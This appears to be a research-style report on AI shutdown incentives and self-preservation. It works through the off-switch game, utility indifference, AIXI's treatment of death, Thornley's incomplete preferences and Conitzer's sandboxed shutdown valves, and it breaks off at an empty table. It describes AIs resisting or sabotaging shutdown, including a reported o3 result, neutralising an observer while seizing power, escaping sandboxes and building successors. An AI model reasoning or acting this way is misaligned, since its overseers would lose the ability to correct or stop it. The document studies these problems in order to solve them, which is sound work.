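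The story gives no numbers, but the calculation is easy to reconstruct. Let the utility of surviving with the current goals be 100, of being destroyed 0, and of reverting −900, since the old AGI would kill everyone. If the probability of reversion is p, surviving has an expected utility of

100 × (1 − p) − 900 × p = 100 − 1,000p

and the AGI should destroy itself if p is above 10%. Searching for the virus can be a better option even then. At p = 20%, surviving without a search is worth −100. A search that costs 5 and cuts the risk to 2% brings the value up to 75, which is much better than the 0 from destruction.

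Destruction is worth considering because of how much harm the reverted AGI would do. If it would do nothing useful instead, reverting would also have a utility of 0, and surviving would be at least as good as destruction however likely reversion was. So an agent has a reason to die for its goals only if the agent it might become would work against them. With a higher risk of reversion, the AGI's new goals would have given it a reason to turn itself off, even though it had given up its old goals to avoid being turned off.

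Philosophers disagree about whether rationality requires an agent to protect its goals. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue that instrumental rationality, meaning the choice of effective means to one's ends, does not require this. The calculation above doesn't depend on such a requirement, because the AGI gives a very low ranking to a future in which everyone dies, and its own reversion could bring about that future.

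### Letting someone else decide

The agents in these cases know what they value and only have to predict what will happen. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) consider a robot that is unsure of its own utility function. It tries to maximise a particular human's utility, but the human can't write down their utility function, so the robot has to estimate it.

The robot has a plan. It can carry out the plan without asking, switch itself off, or defer, which means proposing the plan and waiting for the human to allow it or switch the robot off. Being off has a utility of 0.

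Suppose the robot thinks that the plan is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4, and that the human knows which.

| The robot's choice | If the plan is good (0.6) | If the plan is bad (0.4) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts without asking | +10 | −20 | −2 |
| Switches itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defers to the human | +10 | 0 | 6 |

Deferring is best because the human uses the switch only when the plan is bad. The robot accepts a 40% chance of being switched off, although it places no value on being off in itself. The human's decision reflects information the robot lacks, and if the human presses the switch, being off is better by the robot's own standards than carrying out the plan.

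Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, for any plan, if the human allows it exactly when its utility is not negative, deferring to the human is never worse for the robot than acting without asking or switching itself off. Deferring is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the plan could be either good or bad. It beats the next-best option by the smaller of two amounts. One is the expected loss the robot avoids by not acting on a bad plan, here 0.4 × 20 = 8. The other is the expected gain it would give up by switching itself off when the plan is good, here 0.6 × 10 = 6. The result also holds for a robot that is almost certain its plan is good, but the advantage is then small.

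Whether the robot is shut down has to depend on whether the plan is good. If lightning shut the robot down 40% of the time regardless of the plan, waiting would be worth 0.6 × (−2) = −1.2, and the robot should switch itself off instead. If the plan were worth +4 on average, waiting would be worth 0.6 × 4 = 2.4, and the robot should protect itself from the lightning and act.

Human judgement is somewhere between perfect knowledge and lightning. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. To study the cases in between, they assume that the robot's beliefs about the plan's utility follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of deferring, written Δ, is then

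Δ = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(C)

where E[π′] measures how much more likely the human becomes to allow a plan as the plan gets better, and Pr(C) is the probability that the human overrules the robot's best guess. Uncertainty about the plan and good human judgement both favour deferring, while a strong opinion either way counts against it. If Δ is negative, the robot acts on its own when it expects the plan to be good and switches itself off when it expects the plan to be bad. So an unreliable human doesn't always make the robot fight for its survival, and may instead lead it to shut down without waiting for an answer.

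Making the robot more uncertain strengthens its incentive to defer but also makes its choices worse, an effect that grows with the number of plans it has to choose from, so designers can't solve the problem by making it as uncertain as possible. The game assumes that the robot can learn about the human's utility only from the human's decision about the switch. If it had another source of information, it might disable the switch, consult that source and then decide for itself.

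Nate Soares and colleagues studied a separate approach in 2015, which adjusts the robot's utility function to make it indifferent to being switched off. The robot in the off-switch game needs no such adjustment, because it has a positive reason to leave the switch alone.

### When the robot should not defer

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, gives two reasons why a robot that is uncertain about human preferences might still not defer. One is that it might not want to learn. I. J. Good's 1967 theorem shows that free information never makes an expected-utility maximiser foreseeably worse off, but it assumes the agent is certain it will update its probabilities correctly. A physical machine should have some doubt about this, because correct updating can take an impractical amount of computation and the updating mechanism may fail. Neth argues that even the smallest such doubt makes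 it rational to refuse free information in some situations. Agents that give extra weight to the worst case may also refuse it, because the information could mislead them.

The other reason applies even to a robot that always values learning. In Neth's example, a robot called Rob is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the hotel's value to Alice is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90, so booking without asking has an expected value of 40. Alice has a 90% chance of liking the hotel, and its average value if she does is 45. Deferring to a perfectly reliable Alice is therefore worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, only half a point more than booking without asking.

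Now suppose that with probability ε Alice's answer is the opposite of what she really prefers, because Rob mishears her or because she is deceiving herself. The value of deferring becomes

0.9 × (1 − ε) × 45 − 0.1 × ε × 5 = 40.5 − 41ε

which is below 40 once ε is greater than about 1.2%. With more errors than that, Rob should book the hotel without asking. For the plan worth +10 or −20, the same kind of error reduces the value of deferring to 6 − 14ε, so the robot should still defer unless the human is wrong more than about 43% of the time. Small errors matter only when the robot is already confident, but a robot that is confident and mistaken is the one that people would most need to switch off.

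Rob can be willing to hear Alice's answer even if he refuses to defer to her. If Alice is wrong 2% of the time, hearing her answer and then choosing freely is worth 40, the same as booking outright, because Rob would book regardless of what she said. Deferring is worth slightly less because he can no longer ignore her answer. Good's theorem is about free information, so it doesn't apply to handing over the decision.

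Neth accepts that ignoring Alice when she is probably wrong is rational from Rob's point of view, and reasonable if Rob's initial probabilities are reasonable. But the game was attractive because designers would not have to specify human preferences correctly in advance. If the robot's willingness to defer depends on its initial probabilities, designers have to get those right instead, which is presumably just as hard. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) notes a similar weakness: a robot that is too sure of what a human wants, and knows the human to be irrational, has less incentive to defer.

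Neth allows that such robots might defer most of the time, but sees no good reason to think that failures would be extremely rare, and a single failure could be irreversible. In Neth's example, a confident robot carries out a climate plan without asking and permanently turns the sky orange.

### How general the drive is

Omohundro begins with a goal that survival clearly serves. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, instead asks what we could predict about a superintelligent agent, Sia, if we knew nothing about her goals. Gallow represents this ignorance by giving every complete way the world could go a random score for how much Sia wants it. The scores are independent and have the same average.

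For any two actions, Sia is then just as likely to prefer one as the other. If her only options are to destroy herself or to carry on, the chance that she prefers to carry on is one-half. Survival might be useful to her, but that doesn't make it rational to pursue. Similarly, Gallow argues, being a billionaire would help with many goals, yet most people don't try to become one because of the time it would take and the risk of failure.

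Gallow finds some biases when Sia has more than two options or a series of choices. Sia is more likely to choose actions that leave less to chance, to keep her current desires in many decisions, and to take options that allow more choices later. For example, suppose she sees ten prizes, one a day, and can take only one. The first has a one-in-ten chance of being her favourite, so she will probably wait. This bias towards later choices might look like a drive to survive, since a dead agent makes no choices.

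But an option that leaves Sia more choices later can also be more dangerous. Gallow's counterexample is Russian roulette. Sia can take a safe option that ends the game, or play a round that kills her with probability one-sixth and, if she survives, gives her the same choice again. If the game lasts at most three rounds, she has four plans: stop at once, or play one, two or three rounds. Three of the four begin with a round of roulette, so if Sia is equally likely to favour any plan, she is more likely to risk her life than to protect it. The bias towards leaving less to chance doesn't reliably favour survival either, because if Sia is a novel and disruptive agent, the future may be harder to predict with her in it.

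These results depend on choosing Sia's desires at random. Because each world is scored independently, knowing how much she likes a world with 1,000 paperclips doesn't help us predict how much she would like an otherwise identical world with 1,001. The goals in Omohundro's examples are much more orderly, since more chess or more paperclips is always better. Gallow grants that training an agent for a task might make it more likely to want to do that task, but sets this aside. If an agent does want to do its task, continuing to work usually serves that goal, so the argument for survival applies unless one of the exceptions does. Gallow's results show that a drive to survive doesn't follow from rationality alone, but not that it would be rare among agents that people build for a purpose.

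Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, considers the related claim that power is useful for a wide range of goals. He concludes that the claim contains at least an element of truth but may be of limited use for prediction. One difficulty is that an agent's options can't always be ranked by power. If the paperclip machine hands its parts to a successor, for example, it has no power left, but the world is better equipped to make paperclips. Whether this counts as a gain or a loss depends on the machine's goals.

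Experiments on language models provide only weak evidence on this question. EA Crux Project's *Power-Seeking AI*, an undated secondary summary, reports that OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its own shutdown in 79% of trials without an explicit instruction to allow it, and in 7% with one. This result fits Omohundro's argument, but it also fits a model that has learned to finish its tasks and treats shutdown as an obstacle, without comparing the futures in which it is on or off. The large effect of one instruction suggests that resistance depends heavily on how the model interprets its orders. Low resistance would not refute the argument either, because an agent whose goal is not served by survival has no reason to resist. A better test would vary whether shutdown helps or harms the task. If a model were pursuing the task as an expected-utility maximiser, it should resist a shutdown that leaves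 the work unfinished and accept one that hands the work to a better system.

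## The value an agent gives to being dead

An agent that compares living with dying needs a value for each, and the value it gives to death can decide the comparison. The AGI that feared turning back into a paperclip maximiser valued destruction at 0, so a risk of reversion above 10% was enough to justify destruction. If it had valued destruction at −200, it should have accepted a risk of up to 30% to stay alive.

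The paperclip machine can value its own death by estimating how many paperclips the world will contain afterwards. An agent that adds up its own rewards can't do this, because the rewards stop when it dies. But a sum that stops has the same total as one that continues with zeros, so such an agent treats everything after its death as worth zero unless its designers decide otherwise.

### Death as a missing percept

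Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, worked out what follows from that zero for the idealised agent AIXI. AIXI treats each possible environment as a program that turns actions into percepts. An environment's starting weight is 2 to the power −K, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program for it, so an environment that takes ten more bits to describe than another starts with about a thousandth of its weight. As percepts arrive, AIXI shifts weight towards the environments that predicted them. No real computer could do this exactly, and Martin and colleagues warn that real agents may behave differently.

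Some of these programs fall silent. A program may go on computing forever without producing another percept, and no general method can find all such programs and strike them off the list (a consequence of the halting problem in computer science). The probabilities that AIXI gives to the possible next percepts can therefore add up to less than 1. Mathematicians call a defective distribution of this kind a semimeasure, and the shortfall is the semimeasure loss:

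L = 1 − Σ ν(e | h, a)

Here h is the history so far, a is the action the agent has just taken, and ν(e | h, a) is the probability that hypothesis ν assigns to percept e. If a hypothesis assigns probability 0.5 to a green light, 0.3 to a red light and 0 to every other percept, the loss is 0.2.

Martin and colleagues interpret this loss as the probability that the agent dies. They argue that if no percept comes, the agent's policy has no input and the agent never acts again. By death they mean only that the agent permanently stops perceiving and acting.

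One can also model death as a state the agent never leaves. In this death-state, the agent receives the same percept at every step, whatever it does. The percept includes a reward, so the designer has to choose the reward's value.

The two models are equivalent when the reward for death is 0. To prove this (their Theorem 5), Martin and colleagues take any environment with some semimeasure loss and construct a second one that assigns the missing probability to a "death percept", which has a reward of 0 and then repeats forever. The second environment's probabilities add up to 1. The death percept adds only zero terms to the value of a policy, so every policy has the same value in both environments, and a reward-maximising agent behaves the same way in both. AIXI therefore acts as if death had a reward of 0, although its definition doesn't explicitly assign one.

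### What happens when the rewards shift

Martin and colleagues isolate the effect of giving death a value of 0 by using AIμ, an agent like AIXI that already knows its true environment. They assume that at least one available action has a nonzero value, since otherwise the agent has nothing to decide. If all rewards are zero or positive, AIμ never takes an action that leads to certain, immediate death (Theorem 7), because that action has a value of 0 and some other action has a positive value. If all rewards are negative, AIμ takes such an action whenever one is available (Theorem 8), because every other action has a value below 0.

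Suppose AIμ expects an average reward of 0.6 per step if it stays alive, on a scale from 0 to 1, and has a switch that is certain to kill it. Its designers then subtract 1 from every reward, so the scale runs from −1 to 0.

| Rewards | Staying alive | Dying | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original scale | 0.6 | 0 | Stays alive |
| 1 subtracted from every reward, death left at 0 | −0.4 | 0 | Throws the switch |
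| 1 subtracted from every reward and from death | −0.4 | −1 | Stays alive |

Adding the same number to the utility of every complete outcome changes no choice, but subtracting 1 from every reward can change one. A reward, like one of the orchard machine's yearly harvests, is only part of an outcome, so the subtraction penalises long lives more than short ones. When the designers also lower the value of the death-state, as in the last row, every outcome falls by the same amount and the machine makes its original choice again. Doubling every reward would also leave the choice unchanged, because the death-state's value of zero would still be zero.

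The two theorems cover only certain death, and rewards that are all on one side of zero. Where an action merely risks death, a smaller shift can change the agent's behaviour. In Wyeth and Hutter's "perilous" environment, always taking the safe reward of 1 had a value of 1, and always taking the risky reward of 2 had a value of 2/3. If the designers subtract an amount c from both rewards, the values become

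1 − c for always playing safe

(2 − c)/3 for always taking the risk

and these are equal when c is 1/2. With c = 0.6, the safe action brings 0.4 and the dangerous one 1.4. Playing safe is then worth 0.4 and taking the risk about 0.47, so the agent gambles with its life at every step, even though it can only ever receive positive rewards. It has nothing against living. It just expects to lose less by dying than it did before.

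Martin and colleagues conclude that the range of the rewards controls the agent's drive to preserve itself. With rewards from 0 to 1, death is as bad as the worst possible future, and with rewards from −1 to 0 it is as good as the best. In most reinforcement learning, where the probabilities add up to 1, a designer can use either range and get the same behaviour. A designer who switches ranges in a universal agent such as AIXI may change its attitude to death without noticing. The remedy is to put the death-state into the model explicitly and give it a reward on the same scale as the others, but someone must still decide what that reward should be.

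### What an agent learns by surviving

AIXI, unlike AIμ, has to estimate its chance of dying. If its environment is safe, the estimate goes to zero as it gathers experience. Martin and colleagues show that the estimate also goes to zero when the environment is dangerous.

Suppose an agent considers two hypotheses, one safe and one risky, equally likely. They are identical in everything the agent might perceive, but under the risky one it has a 10% chance of dying at each step. Surviving a step has probability 1 under the safe hypothesis and 0.9 under the risky one, so each step the agent survives lowers the odds on the risky one by a tenth.

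| Steps survived | Belief in the risky hypothesis | Estimated chance of dying at the next step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5% |
| 10 | 26% | 2.6% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 0.05% |

If the risky hypothesis is true, the agent has a 10% chance of dying at every step. Out of 1,000 such agents, about five would survive 50 steps, and each of the five would then estimate its risk of dying at the next step as one in 2,000.

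Even if its arithmetic is correct, an agent can't learn from the only event that could raise its belief in the risky hypothesis relative to the safe one, which is its own death. Martin and colleagues prove that the odds on a risky environment, compared with the safe version of the same environment, can never rise while the agent lives (Theorem 10). They also prove that AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying, given the actions it takes, tends to zero if it lives long enough (Theorem 11). The more danger AIXI survives, the more confident it becomes that it is safe, and the further its behaviour departs from that of AIμ, which knows the risk.

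AIXI can become certain that it will live forever while still believing that some actions would kill it, because its survival is evidence only against dangers it has been exposed to. Suppose it stands near a cliff, and at every step it can either stay where it is, which is perfectly safe, or jump, which is certainly fatal. AIXI never jumps. As long as it stays put, the hypothesis that the jump is fatal and the hypothesis that it is harmless predict the same percepts, so surviving gives AIXI no reason to favour the second over the first.

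### Whether the missing probability means death

The value AIXI gives an outcome depends only on what it perceives before it dies, so the zero in its calculation is not an estimate of how the world will go afterwards. Wyeth and Hutter allow utilities for histories that break off, which helps to some extent. The paperclip machine's designers could assign 1,350, the expected number of paperclips, to any history that ends with the button. If the stamping line had a gauge that the machine could read first, they could assign 1,500 to a history with a good reading and 0 to one with a bad reading. But the value after a good reading would stay at 1,500 even if the line jammed the next day for a reason that no percept revealed. A utility function over percepts can include a forecast of the world after the agent's death, but it can't be about that world in the way the forestry machine's is.

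Wyeth and Hutter also question whether the semimeasure loss has anything to do with death. A program that stops producing percepts may just be a hypothesis that makes no further predictions, rather than a description of a world in which the agent dies. They know of no strong argument that programs tend to stop this way when the agent is in danger. They propose that treating the missing probability as ignorance is equally natural. If a hypothesis assigns 0.5 to a green light and 0.3 to a red one, the other 0.2 could belong to either, so the probability of green is between 0.5 and 0.7.

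An agent with a range of probabilities needs a rule for choosing. Wyeth and Hutter examine a pessimistic one, the Choquet integral, which assigns the missing probability in whatever way is worst for the agent. If green brings a reward of 1 and red brings 0, the rule assigns the missing 0.2 to red, which gives the gamble a value of 0.5.

When the possible rewards include 0 and are never negative, the worst continuation after a silence is a reward of 0 at every later step. This is equivalent to the death-state, so the two readings give every policy the same value. They differ on other scales. If rewards range from −1 to 0, the worst continuation is −1 at every later step. An agent that can expect −0.4 by carrying on will then avoid the silence, whereas on the death reading it would seek the silence because death is worth 0. Under the pessimistic rule, the worst continuation shifts with the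 reward scale, so subtracting 1 from every reward no longer changes the agent's choices.

The perilous environment shows what can go wrong with this. Its only rewards are 1 and 2, so a pessimist that treats silence as ignorance assumes that it will still collect at least 1 per step after the silence begins. Always taking the dangerous action is then worth

1 + (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = 4/3

where the 1 is what it expects to receive at worst and the series is the extra reward while percepts keep coming. Playing safe is worth only 1. If the silence really is death, this agent takes a one-half risk of it at every step in the belief that it has nothing to lose.

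Wyeth and Hutter acknowledge that ignorance doesn't by itself justify pessimism. An agent could instead ignore the hypotheses that have stopped producing output and scale up the rest until their probabilities add up to 1, but it would then assign zero probability to its own death. In favour of the pessimistic rule, they show that, for a wide class of utility functions, a computer can approximate the resulting values from below, which isn't generally possible on the death reading when rewards can be negative. This makes the rule mathematically convenient, but it doesn't settle what a program that stops producing output is evidence of, and the same agent should act in opposite ways under the two readings.

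### Agents that want to be switched off

Martin and colleagues suggest a use for an agent with negative rewards. People have proposed tripwires that would shut down an advanced AI if it met some condition, but the designers would have to specify the condition and enforce it against a system that might be clever enough to get round it. An agent that seeks death needs no such enforcement, because it would destroy itself as soon as it was able to, instead of improving itself further. Martin and colleagues admit that such an agent would itself be dangerous, and that giving it a reasonably safe way to die is a serious design problem. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) objects that the agent would be fairly safe but not very useful, since it would shut itself down instead of doing any work.

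Conitzer's *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* proposes using an AI's desire to be shut down as a safety measure. The AI's primary goal is to be switched off, and its second is to help people if it can't achieve the first. It runs inside two nested sandboxes, or isolated computing environments, with the off switch between them. The inner sandbox is deliberately weak, while the outer one is as strong as the designers can make it. If the AI can't escape the inner sandbox, its best remaining option is to help people. If it has a dangerous ability, it can use that ability to reach the switch. For example, designers worried about unrestricted web access can set up a website that shuts the AI down as soon as the AI visits it.

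The more the AI values being off over being helpful, the smaller the chance of escape needed to draw it away from its work. Suppose being off is worth 10, a completed task is worth 1, and the AI has time either to do the task or to attempt an escape. It will do the task if its chance of escaping is below 10% and attempt to escape if the chance is higher. If being off took absolute priority, it would attempt to escape at any chance above zero.

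The wording of the goal matters too. An AI whose goal is to have the button pressed might find a way to press it without being shut down, then gather resources to keep pressing it. An AI whose goal is just to be off might achieve that some other way, such as by blowing up the world, to use Conitzer's example. Conitzer suggests making the goal to press the button and thereby shut down. Even then, the AI might delay while it rearranged its surroundings to make sure the plan would succeed. The designers might also undo the safeguard by restarting the AI after each shutdown with a slightly stronger inner sandbox until it was back at work.

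### Making the two values equal

Most designers would prefer an agent that doesn't mind whether people switch it off. Arbital's *Utility indifference* describes the goal as an AI that wants to keep its off switch working but wants neither to prevent people from pressing it nor to cause them to. This is hard to achieve because an agent that chooses by expected utility will usually want one or the other.

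*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) sets out a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley about when an agent will interfere with its own shutdown button. Suppose the chance of a press is 50% if the agent leaves the button alone, 10% if it tries to prevent a press, and 90% if it tries to cause one. If the agent values staying on at 0.6 and being off at 0, leaving the button alone is worth 0.30, preventing a press 0.54, and causing one 0.06, so it tries to prevent a press. If it values staying on at −0.4 instead, the same options are worth −0.20, −0.36 and −0.04, so it tries to cause one. The agent has no reason to interfere only when staying on and being off have exactly the same value, and a small change in its prospects would then give it a reason.

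Thornley's theorem assumes, among other things, that the agent cares only about results and not about whether it has tampered with the button. Thorstad points out that some natural replies reject this assumption. A dog that finds something disgusting on a walk would prefer to eat it, but drops it when its owner asks. Similarly, an agent might prefer to stay on but still prefer to shut down when asked.

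Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, keeps the assumption and makes the two values equal by construction. It is an early version of the approach that Soares and colleagues studied in 2015. The AI is connected to explosives, and a chance event X, such as a quantum measurement, determines whether they go off. If X comes out as 1, they do, and if it comes out as 0, they don't. The designers replace the AI's utility function u with a new function v:

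v(w) = u(w) if X comes out as 0 or never takes place

v(w) = u(w) − U(E₁) + U(E₀) if X comes out as 1

Here w is an outcome, and E is the set of all outcomes that share w's history up to the moment of X. U(E₁) is the expected utility of the outcomes in E in which the explosives go off, and U(E₀) is that of the outcomes in which they don't.

Suppose the paperclip machine expects to make 900 more paperclips if the explosives fail and none if they go off. The adjustment adds 900 to the utility of every outcome with an explosion, so the machine now expects the same utility either way. If it had expected to make only 500 more, the adjustment would have added 500. The designers needn't understand what the machine is planning, because the compensation is calculated from the machine's own expectations.

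The amount has to be exact. Suppose the designers had given an explosion the value of complete success, which for this machine is 1,000 paperclips. The machine has only a 90% chance of making them, so it would choose to blow itself up, for a value of 1,000, over carrying on, for an expected value of 900.

Armstrong's post *AI indifference through utility manipulation* shows why the adjustment has to match outcomes by their history. Armstrong first planned to compare the average value of all outcomes without an explosion to that of all outcomes with one, but the philosopher Nick Bostrom found a flaw. Suppose there are four equally likely outcomes, two without an explosion, worth 2 and 0, and two with an explosion, both worth 0. The averages are 1 and 0, so the adjustment adds 1 to each explosion outcome. If the AI then learns something that rules out the second outcome of each kind, no explosion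 is worth 2 and an explosion is worth 1, so the AI again has a reason to protect itself. Matching outcomes that share a history prevents this, because anything the AI learns before X rules out both outcomes in a matched pair or neither.

The post also illustrates the purpose of indifference with an AI that is considering seizing power while a human observer sits ready to detonate explosives that would destroy it. The AI can neutralise the observer first, with a 2% risk that the whole attempt fails, or ignore the observer, with a 1% risk. Success is worth 1 and failure 0. Under the AI's original utility function, an explosion is also worth 0, so ignoring the observer would be close to worthless because the explosives would almost certainly go off. After the adjustment, an explosion counts as success, so ignoring the observer is worth 0.99 and neutralising the observer 0.98. The AI therefore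 leaves the observer alone and is destroyed when the explosives go off.

A reader of the post noted that the adjusted AI acts as if it were certain that X would be 0. It is indifferent only to these explosives, so it would still have reason to hide its plans from anyone who could stop it another way, such as by cutting off the power.

### The lottery objection

Another reader argued that an indifferent agent would use death to cancel its losses, arranging to die after every disappointment. Suppose a lottery ticket loses 1 unit of utility with probability 99% and gains 99 with probability 1%. Its expected value is 0, so the agent has no reason to buy it. But the agent could buy the ticket and commit itself to dying if it loses. It would then survive only if it won, so surviving would be worth 99. If indifference makes dying as good as surviving, then dying is also worth 99, and the plan is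 worth 99 whether the ticket wins or loses.

Armstrong replied that the adjustment compares outcomes with the same history up to X. By the time the agent sets off the detonator, it has already lost the lottery. The matching outcomes in which the explosives fail are ones in which it is alive and 1 unit worse off, so the value of dying is −1 there too. The plan is therefore worth

0.01 × 99 + 0.99 × (−1) = 0

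which is no better than leaving the ticket alone.

The reader then proposed a version in which the agent never learns whether it has won. It builds a second agent to play the lottery and kill the first if the ticket loses, then stops observing anything. The post had grouped outcomes by what the AI could observe before X, so the winning and losing histories, which look identical to this AI, would fall into one group. Nearly all the survivors in that group would be winners, so dying would again be worth about 99.

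This objection works against the post's definition but not against the one in Armstrong's formal paper, which matches outcomes by what has actually happened, whether or not the AI has observed it. The paper's adjustment is also tied to one particular chance event, so an agent that arranges to die another way gets no compensation. The reader accepted both points and withdrew the objection. By the same reasoning, bribes offered before X make no difference. A prize for surviving raises the value of both results equally, and the adjustment cancels a prize for dying.

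A harder problem is that an agent can be indifferent to its own end and still care about its goal. Such an agent may create a successor to pursue the goal, then end itself or let people switch it off, without giving anything up. Armstrong raised this problem against a related design in *A probabilistic off-switch that the agent is indifferent to*, a post its author has since disowned. Conitzer similarly worries that an AI that wants to be off might first release other powerful systems to make sure it stays off.

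### Declining to compare

Thornley's own 2025 proposal drops the requirement that an agent be able to rank a short life against a long one. The agent has preferences only between trajectories of the same length, where a trajectory is roughly a possible life of the agent, step by step until shutdown. It might prefer making five paperclips before a shutdown at noon to making four in the same time, but have no preference between either of these and making a thousand before a shutdown at midnight.

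Having no preference between two things is different from valuing them equally. Thornley's example is someone who has no preference between pistachio and mint ice cream. If they valued the two equally, adding chocolate chips to the mint would make them prefer it to pistachio. Yet they may prefer mint with chips to plain mint and still have no preference between either of them and pistachio. No utility function can represent this, because pistachio would need the same number as plain mint and also the same number as mint with chips, which is higher. The theorem about the button doesn't apply to such an agent, because the balance it describes is fragile only when an agent can place every result on one scale.

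Thornley uses "no preference" to mean that the agent chooses at random between the two options. This could be alarming if one of them were to resist shutdown. Thornley replies that a competent agent is never certain when it will be shut down, so it actually chooses between gambles that give some probability to every length of time before shutdown. An agent that has no preference between several results shouldn't give anything up to make one of them more likely, just as someone who doesn't mind which ice cream flavour a wheel picks wouldn't bribe the seller to rig it.

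Thornley considers a case in which the agent cares only about paperclips. The agent loses one paperclip by resisting shutdown, but resisting makes an early shutdown much less likely.

| The agent's choice | Paperclips if shutdown comes early | Paperclips if shutdown comes late | Chance of early shutdown | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allows shutdown | 1 | 3 | 90% | 1.2 |
| Resists shutdown | 0 | 2 | 10% | 1.8 |

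An expected-utility maximiser resists shutdown, because resisting gives 1.8 expected paperclips and allowing it gives 1.2. Thornley's agent compares the options separately for early and late shutdown. Allowing shutdown gives 1 paperclip instead of 0 if it comes early, and 3 instead of 2 if it comes late. Allowing it is better in both cases, so the agent does. It behaves like someone who is convinced they can't affect when they will die and makes the best of whatever time they get.

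The argument requires that resisting shutdown leave the agent worse off at one length and better off at none. Thornley thinks this is almost always true, since time and energy used to resist can't go into making paperclips, but describes two kinds of exception. First, the agent might build its factory on top of the shutdown button because that is the most convenient site. Having several ways to shut it down should be enough to deal with this. Second, the agent might take successful resistance as a sign of its own power. If it expected to make ten paperclips at the second step after resisting and surviving, resisting would be better in the late column and worse in the early one, so the principle wouldn't decide between resisting and not resisting. Thornley expects such an agent to put very little effort into resisting, because surviving after a feeble effort would be even stronger evidence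 of power.

The agent may also build successors that lack its neutrality. Thornley replies that the easiest successor to make is an exact copy, which would also be neutral, and that a different kind of agent would probably need its own training, which people would be more likely to notice.

Another objection to preferences with such gaps is that an agent may end up with a worse option than it started with, by trading through a third option that it doesn't compare with either. An agent that noticed this might fill in the gaps to protect itself. Thornley replies that the agent can instead make a plan at the start and stick to it. Some philosophers consider that irrational, but a designer only needs it to be possible. In tests on simple reinforcement-learning agents, Thornley and colleagues gave lower rewards for repeatedly choosing trajectories of the same length, and the agents learned to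 vary the length at random while still pursuing their goals.

An agent that is neutral about whether it survives may take large risks with its survival for a small gain. Suppose the paperclip machine can run slowly today and make 20 paperclips, with a 10% chance of burning out tonight, or run fast and make 30, with a 90% chance. If it survives the night, it will make 1,000 more. The expected total is 920 if it runs slowly and only 130 if it runs fast. But whether or not it burns out, it will have made ten more paperclips by running fast, so a machine that is neutral about every way it could end will run fast and probably destroy itself. Its designers could try to limit the neutrality to deliberate shutdowns, so that the machine still protected itself otherwise, but they would then have to teach it which endings count as deliberate.

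Thorstad argues more broadly that the technical solutions developed so far for the shutdown problem impose a high "safety tax", meaning that they make systems perform much worse. Whether that loss is justified depends on how strongly future systems would otherwise resist shutdown, and Thorstad thinks the existing arguments for dangerous resistance need substantial further assumptions and evidence. For instance, an agent that wants to stay on might also care about human welfare, in which case a catastrophe would go against its goals as well as ours.

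## Self-destruction as self-modification

So far this report has treated death as an outcome to which the agent assigns a value, but death also changes the agent itself. The paperclip machine bends wire whenever there is wire on the shelf, but after it presses its button it does nothing, whatever happens around it. An agent that rewrites its own program also changes what it will do later, and several researchers use the same model to describe both changes.

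### The case for counting death as a change of policy

Self-modifications come in all sizes. A bug fix might make the machine bend wire slightly faster, a clumsy edit might make it ignore half the wire, and a worse one might make it ignore all of it. At the end of this series is a program that does nothing in response to any history and never changes again. This is the null policy. If each action has one part for what the agent does in the world and another for the policy it will follow next, the null policy is

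null(h) = (do nothing, null)

for every history h. A machine that runs this program and a machine that lies in pieces make the same number of paperclips from then on, namely none. It seems arbitrary to say that only the first has modified itself.

According to *Embedded Agency*, an agent can improve itself because it is made of parts. That also makes it possible for the agent to destroy itself, since anything made of parts can be taken apart. For example, a robot that can replace its own memory chip can also remove it.

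Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, take this view. Their examples of self-modification include a humanoid robot that plugs itself into a computer terminal to patch its code, and a Mars rover that runs itself into a rock and damages its computer. In both cases, the agent's future policy changes.

In 2016 they thought that agents clever enough to discover unexpected ways of modifying themselves might be some time off. *MOSS* (2026) lists several research systems, including SICA and the Darwin Gödel Machine, that already rewrite their own code to raise their benchmark scores. It also argues that editing an agent's source code can produce every design that editing its prompts or memory can, and more, because programming languages can express any computation. Such edits could also turn the agent into a program that stops.

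### Three rovers and a rock

In the model of Everitt and colleagues, an action is a pair (a, π′), where a is a world action, such as driving forward, and π′ is the policy that will choose the next action. An agent that doesn't modify itself chooses its current policy every time. Learning from experience doesn't count as self-modification, because a policy bases each action on the whole history and so already specifies how the agent will respond to what it learns. The agent picks π′ from a set of names, such as the set of all computer programs. Some policies have no name, because there are always more policies than names.

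In a second version of the model, the agent chooses its next utility function, u′, instead of its next policy, and acts on u′ from the next step. This gives it much the same powers in practice because, as Bales points out, any behaviour maximises some utility function.

An agent that can change itself needs a way of valuing a future in which it has changed. Everitt and colleagues compare three. Let u be the present utility function, π the present policy, h the history, e the next percept and γ the discount factor. The value of an action is then the expected value, E, of one of these sums:

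hedonistic: E[u′(h, a, e) + γ × V(π)]

ignorant: E[u(h, a, e) + γ × V(π)]

realistic: E[u(h, a, e) + γ × V(π′)]

V is the value of everything that comes later if later choices follow the policy in brackets, calculated by the same rule. A hedonistic agent judges the future by the goals it will have then. An ignorant agent judges it by its present goals but assumes that it will keep following its present policy. A realistic agent also judges by its present goals, but takes account of the policy it will actually follow.

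Suppose the rover's job is to collect samples, and its discount factor is 0.9 per day. If it drives round the rock, it collects samples worth 0.5 every day, starting today, for a discounted total of 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5. The rock contains a sample worth 1, but the rover can only get it by ramming the rock, which wrecks the computer. The rover can also drive round the rock and rewrite its utility function to give everything a score of 1, after which it will stop collecting.

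| How the rover values the future | Drives round | Rams the rock | Rewrites its goal | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
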